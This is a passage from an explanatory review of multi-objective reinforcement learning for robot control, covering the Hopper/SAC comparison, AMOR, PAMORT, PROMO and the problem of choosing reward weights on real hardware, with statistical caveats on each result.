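The SAC agent trained with domain randomisation, like the MORL agents. Throughout training, the experimenters sampled policies from each MORL agent's front, scored them with $f$, and recorded the highest score in each of the six test settings. They gave the SAC agent the same number of runs as there were sampled MORL policies, and took its best run.

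Several MORL algorithms beat SAC by large margins across the six settings. Differences in programming are unlikely to explain this, because CAPQL and both versions of MORL/D extend SAC, and all the SAC-based agents used code from the same library. The advantage was smaller in the other domains, though the leading MORL algorithms still beat or roughly matched SAC in many of them. Each domain had its own reward formula. For Humanoid, Teoh and colleagues cut the multiplier on the bonus for not falling from 5 to 2 because the bonus was dominating the other terms, an example of the hand-tuning that MORL is meant to avoid.

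They also looked at which weights had produced the best Hopper episodes of one algorithm, MORL/D SB+PSA:

| Hopper setting | What the best weights favoured | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Forward speed | Leans forward and covers more distance |
| Slippery | A balance of speed and torso height | Stays upright to avoid slipping |
| Hard (slippery floor, uneven masses, loose joints) | Torso height and low control cost | Stays stable and avoids abrupt movements |

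The SAC agent behaved the same way everywhere and failed in the harshest conditions. Teoh and colleagues conclude that there may be no single reward formula that works best in all environments, even for a fixed goal such as moving forward.

The shift in weights makes physical sense, but each row describes the highest-scoring episode in its setting, so luck may have influenced which weights scored highest. MORL/D also trains a separate network for each weighting, so the best network may have scored highest because its training went well rather than because of its weights. Knowing whether similar weights scored highest in all five training runs would help.

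### Possible causes of the lead

The formula $f$ is itself a single reward, and in any one setting no policy can score higher on $f$ than the one that maximises it there. The MORL agents therefore lead because SAC, trained on $f$ across many settings, didn't find a policy good enough for each of them, not because $f$ failed to express the goal.

One cause is the way the experimenters chose the MORL policies. They picked the best policy for each setting using its score in that setting, as expected utility also does. Suppose SAC's policy averages 1,000 points, with a standard deviation of 50 between runs, and a MORL agent has 16 policies whose scores average 900, with a standard deviation of 200. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 SAC runs will score about 1,090 and the best of the 16 MORL policies about 1,250. Giving SAC extra runs doesn't make the comparison equal, because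 they repeat one policy while the MORL agent tries 16 different ones. The variety helps a user who can try all 16 policies on the new floor, but a user who has to pick one blindly gets 900 on average and would be better off with SAC.

The MORL agents also had a reward for torso height, which $f$ leaves out. The best-performing weights in the slippery and hard settings both favoured it. Staying tall probably helps a hopping robot not to fall, so the height reward may have taught the MORL agents something useful that SAC had to learn without it. A SAC agent trained on a single reward of $f$ plus a height term might have learned it too.

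Finally, the choice of policy carries information about the floor. In the earlier example with two gaits, choosing the gait to suit each floor raised the average utility, but a single-reward robot that could see the floor would do just as well. SAC had only a short history to infer the friction and masses from, whereas the experimenters chose a policy using the results of whole episodes.

Two experiments could separate these causes. One would give SAC the friction, masses and damping as inputs. The other would train several SAC agents on different reward formulas, including some with a height term, and choose the best agent in each setting exactly as for MORL. If MORL still led in both, that would be good evidence that training on separate rewards itself helps.

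The Hopper comparison is part of a wider dispute. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that maximising a single reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*, and Vamplew also co-wrote the Hopper study. The Hopper result is weak evidence on whether one number can express everything a user wants, because the test was designed so that one number did. It is more relevant to deciding what to train on when nobody knows the conditions in which the agent will work. The case for separate rewards is stronger where users want different things, and there it doesn't depend on the Hopper result. A self-driving car that serves both hurried and nervous passengers needs more than one trade-off, even on a familiar road.

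### Tuning a dancing robot

A physical robot is an unfamiliar environment for any policy trained in simulation, because the simulator never matches the real motors, joints and floor exactly. Designers can't be sure in advance which reward weights will suit the robot. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) set the weights on the robot after training instead of fixing them beforehand.

AMOR's policy makes a robot follow recorded human movements. Most of its seven rewards are for matching some part of the recording, such as the positions of the leg joints or the speed of the body, and one is for smooth motion. The policy takes the reward weights as an input and trains on random ones, so users can later change the weights without retraining it. Training took about five days, with 8,192 simulated robots running in parallel on one graphics processor.

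Alegre and colleagues tested the policy on a two-legged robot with 20 degrees of freedom. With equal weights, the real robot's joints jittered far more than the simulated robot's during a dance performed on the spot. Increasing the weight on smoothness reduced the jitter and brought the real movement closer to the simulated one. Their evidence is recordings of the angles and speeds of three joints in the right leg.

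The other motion was a double pirouette. The team changed the weights while working with the robot and found that the pirouette needed different weights at different moments. A high weight on velocity let the robot build up enough spin at the start, and a higher weight on smoothness helped it come out of the turn. The experiments took about a day. A video shows the finished pirouette, which the team says VMP, an earlier controller with fixed weights, could not perform.

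The paper doesn't report the number of attempts, falls or successes for either motion, so it shows that tuning on a real robot can work, but not how reliably. It also doesn't test a fixed-weight policy trained on the weights that finally suited the dance, so the benefit of having adjustable weights, as opposed to better ones, is mainly that they save time.

At AMOR's pace, training on ten sets of weights in turn would take 50 days, while training once and tuning for a day would take six. Faster training reduces the time saved. *MO-Playground* trained policies for a simulated humanoid with six objectives in about two hours and eleven minutes, so ten retrainings would fit into a day. The comparison is rough because the robot and task were different and *MO-Playground* did not go beyond simulation.

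Training for every weighting can also reduce performance. In simulation, an ordinary agent trained with equal weights learned faster than AMOR and had a higher total reward, though Alegre and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap. This is the reverse of the Hopper result, but the two are compatible because the AMOR comparison didn't select the best weights for each situation afterwards. The reduction isn't always noticeable. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025), a humanoid was about as accurate as the baseline when all the reward weight was on following commands.

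AMOR can also set its weights automatically. A second policy, trained on top of the first, adjusts them continually to make the movement look more like the recordings. On the simulated humanoid, the average joint error was 9.55 degrees with this policy and 10.02 degrees with equal weights, a reduction of about 5%. Equal weights are a weak baseline, since other fixed weights may well have done better.

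### Carrying loose boxes

Physical tests of MORL policies are still rare. *PCHC* (2026), which includes real-world experiments with a humanoid, describes earlier MORL work on robot control as confined to toy scenarios. Two more hardware studies followed in October 2026. Both use the Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, and build on the same walking controller, TAR, so they are not fully independent.

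The more informative of the two, *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026), includes a fixed-reward robot for comparison. The task is to carry a stack of loose boxes on a flat board without edges. Walking briskly makes the boxes slide, so the robot has to slow down to protect them. The method, PAMORT, first trains one policy for all weightings of two objectives, moving well and keeping the boxes in place. It then freezes that policy and trains a second network, the weight adjuster, to choose the weights every 0.08 seconds. The adjuster uses the robot's own joint and body sensors and can't observe the boxes directly.

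The fixed-reward robot used TAR with nearly the same reward terms summed into a single number. Both robots trained in simulation with two boxes, on slopes of up to 40% and steps of up to 15 cm. The table shows how many of ten real-world trials each robot completed.

| Task | Fixed reward, two boxes | PAMORT, two boxes | Fixed reward, three boxes | PAMORT, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% slope | 6 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
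| 44% slope | 5 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 16 cm step | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 20 cm step | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Total out of 40 | 26 | 35 | 28 | 33 |

PAMORT succeeded in 85% of the 80 trials and the fixed-reward robot in 67.5%. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 30 percentage points. Three of the four terrains and the third box were outside the training range, whereas most of the tests in the MORL benchmark stayed within it. The evidence for the third box alone is weaker, since the difference between 33 and 28 successes could easily be due to chance.

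Almost all of PAMORT's lead came from the slopes, where it succeeded 37 times out of 40 and the fixed-reward robot 24 times. On the steps, the totals were 31 and 30. During one climb and descent of the 44% slope, the adjuster put a weight of 0.5 to 0.7 on the boxes while the robot started walking on flat ground, about 0.8 on the way up and about 0.9 on the way down. These changes are sensible, but they don't prove that changing the weights caused the success, because PAMORT's base policy also had twice the computing resources in training and used a different training curriculum and treatment of dropped boxes.

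The simulated tests are useful because they include an estimate of what perfect selection would be worth. Averaged over nine types of terrain and loads of zero to three boxes, the success rates were:

| Method | How it sets the trade-off | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | Before training | 67.1% |
| PAMORT | Continually, from the robot's sensors | 69.9% |
| Best fixed weights for each terrain and load | Afterwards, from the test results | 73.8% |

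The weights in the last row, like those in the Hopper comparison, were chosen using the test results. This gave a gain of 6.7 points over the fixed-reward robot, compared with 2.8 for the adjuster, which didn't use those results. If the Hopper is similar, the MORL agents could lose more than half of their lead when the weights are chosen without the test returns. Namura and colleagues also report that a single well-chosen weighting, used in all conditions, was competitive overall, although finding it required a search over the test conditions.

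Alongside the standard fixed-reward robot, they also trained three single-reward robots with the multipliers on the box rewards reduced to 75%, 50% and 25%. All four came close to part of the front that the MORL policy covered. A few single-reward agents with different reward formulas can therefore offer some of the same choice of trade-offs, though each formula needs its own training run.

### Changing priorities on a walking robot

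The other October study, *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026), tests whether changing the weights has the intended effect on a real robot. It trains one policy with three objectives: following movement commands, keeping the body steady and saving energy. Other requirements for a workable gait, such as the timing of foot contacts, stay in the reward with fixed weights, so the operator doesn't have to set weights that only a specialist would understand.

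Mousa and colleagues tested four weightings on the Go2, one balanced and three with a weight of 0.8 on a single objective. They ran each weighting five times in each of three regimes, for 60 trials in total. The table shows how the quantity that the user asked to improve changed relative to the balanced weighting.

| Objective with weight 0.8 | Quantity measured | Same recorded route | Fast | Slow |
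|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving energy | Energy per metre | −17.9% | −30.4% | −11.3% |
| Following commands | Position error | −24.2% | −25.5% | −38.7% |
| Steadiness | Largest body tilt | −19.4% | −59.0% | −8.7% |

All nine changes are in the intended direction. The largest reductions, which the paper's summary reports, come from the fast and slow regimes, where the route and speed could differ between weightings. The recorded route is therefore the fairer comparison. Saving energy there raised the position error from 0.53 to 0.62 metres. In the slow regime, the steady setting had a large velocity error of 2.2 metres per second, so a weighting can have side effects that you wouldn't expect from its name.

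The policy trained on flat ground, and the hardware trials took place indoors with motion-capture cameras. The trials show that the weights kept their meaning when the policy moved from the simulator to the robot, but they didn't test it on difficult terrain or include a robot trained on a single reward. In simulation, the MORL policy followed commands better and used less energy than separately trained specialists, but was less steady. Unlike AMOR's result, this gives some support to the idea that practising several trade-offs can help with each of them.

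### What it takes to choose on site

To choose the best weights for a new environment, an operator has to find out how the policies behave there. The obvious way is to try them, which is reasonable for a dancing robot in a laboratory but much less so for a robot carrying something fragile on a building site.

Some weightings make the robot fail at its task. Namura and colleagues' base policy often dropped the boxes when the weight on the box objective was below 0.4, which ended the episode early and lowered the scores on both objectives. In Mousa and colleagues' simulations, falls were concentrated near the extreme weightings. An operator who tries the whole range will therefore encounter these failures, and a new floor may make more of the range unsafe.

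Small numbers of trials can also mislead. Suppose one setting succeeds 90% of the time and another 70%. If the operator tries each ten times, the worse setting has about a one in five chance of doing at least as well as the better one. The operator would also see, on average, about four failures in those 20 trials. Comparing 20 weightings at ten trials each would take 200 trials, and a mediocre setting would have more chances to look good by luck.

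Using a simulator avoids the damage, but the simulator must accurately model whatever makes the new place different. If the operator doesn't know how slippery the floor is, they can't use the simulator to find the best weights for it. Some objectives are also hard to simulate. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) gives the example of a four-legged robot's total power use, and calculates that part of the reward from measurements on the real robot.

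A good simulator of the new environment also helps the single-reward agent. If the operator knows the friction and masses well enough to simulate them, a designer could give those values to an agent that takes the context as an input, or train a new agent for that environment. A set of trade-off policies is then valuable mostly because it is quicker to use, or because several people with different priorities will share the robot.

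The remaining option is to choose a cautious trade-off before the robot enters the new environment. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) did this with a motorised arm that balances a pendulum in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*. They searched for controllers that traded performance against robustness. One measure of robustness was how much weaker the motor commands could become before the pendulum fell. From each Pareto front, they picked a controller near the bend, where further gains in either objective start to require large losses in the other, and didn't tune it further.

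They trained five controllers of each kind in simulation and tested each one on the real pendulum five times under each of four conditions, including extra noise and extra mass. Controllers optimised for performance alone failed in 85 of 100 trials. Those chosen from the front for performance and tolerance of weaker motor commands never failed. Controllers from a version that measured robustness to delays failed in 39 trials.

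Nobody had to choose anything on site, so separate objectives can help in changed conditions without trial runs there. But the comparison has the same weakness as the Hopper comparison, because the controllers that did worse had trained without the objective that mattered. A single formula that rewarded both performance and robustness might have worked as well. Each controller also consisted of only four numbers, and the method searched over them directly instead of learning from a reward vector at every step. The result may therefore not carry over to the large networks that control walking robots.
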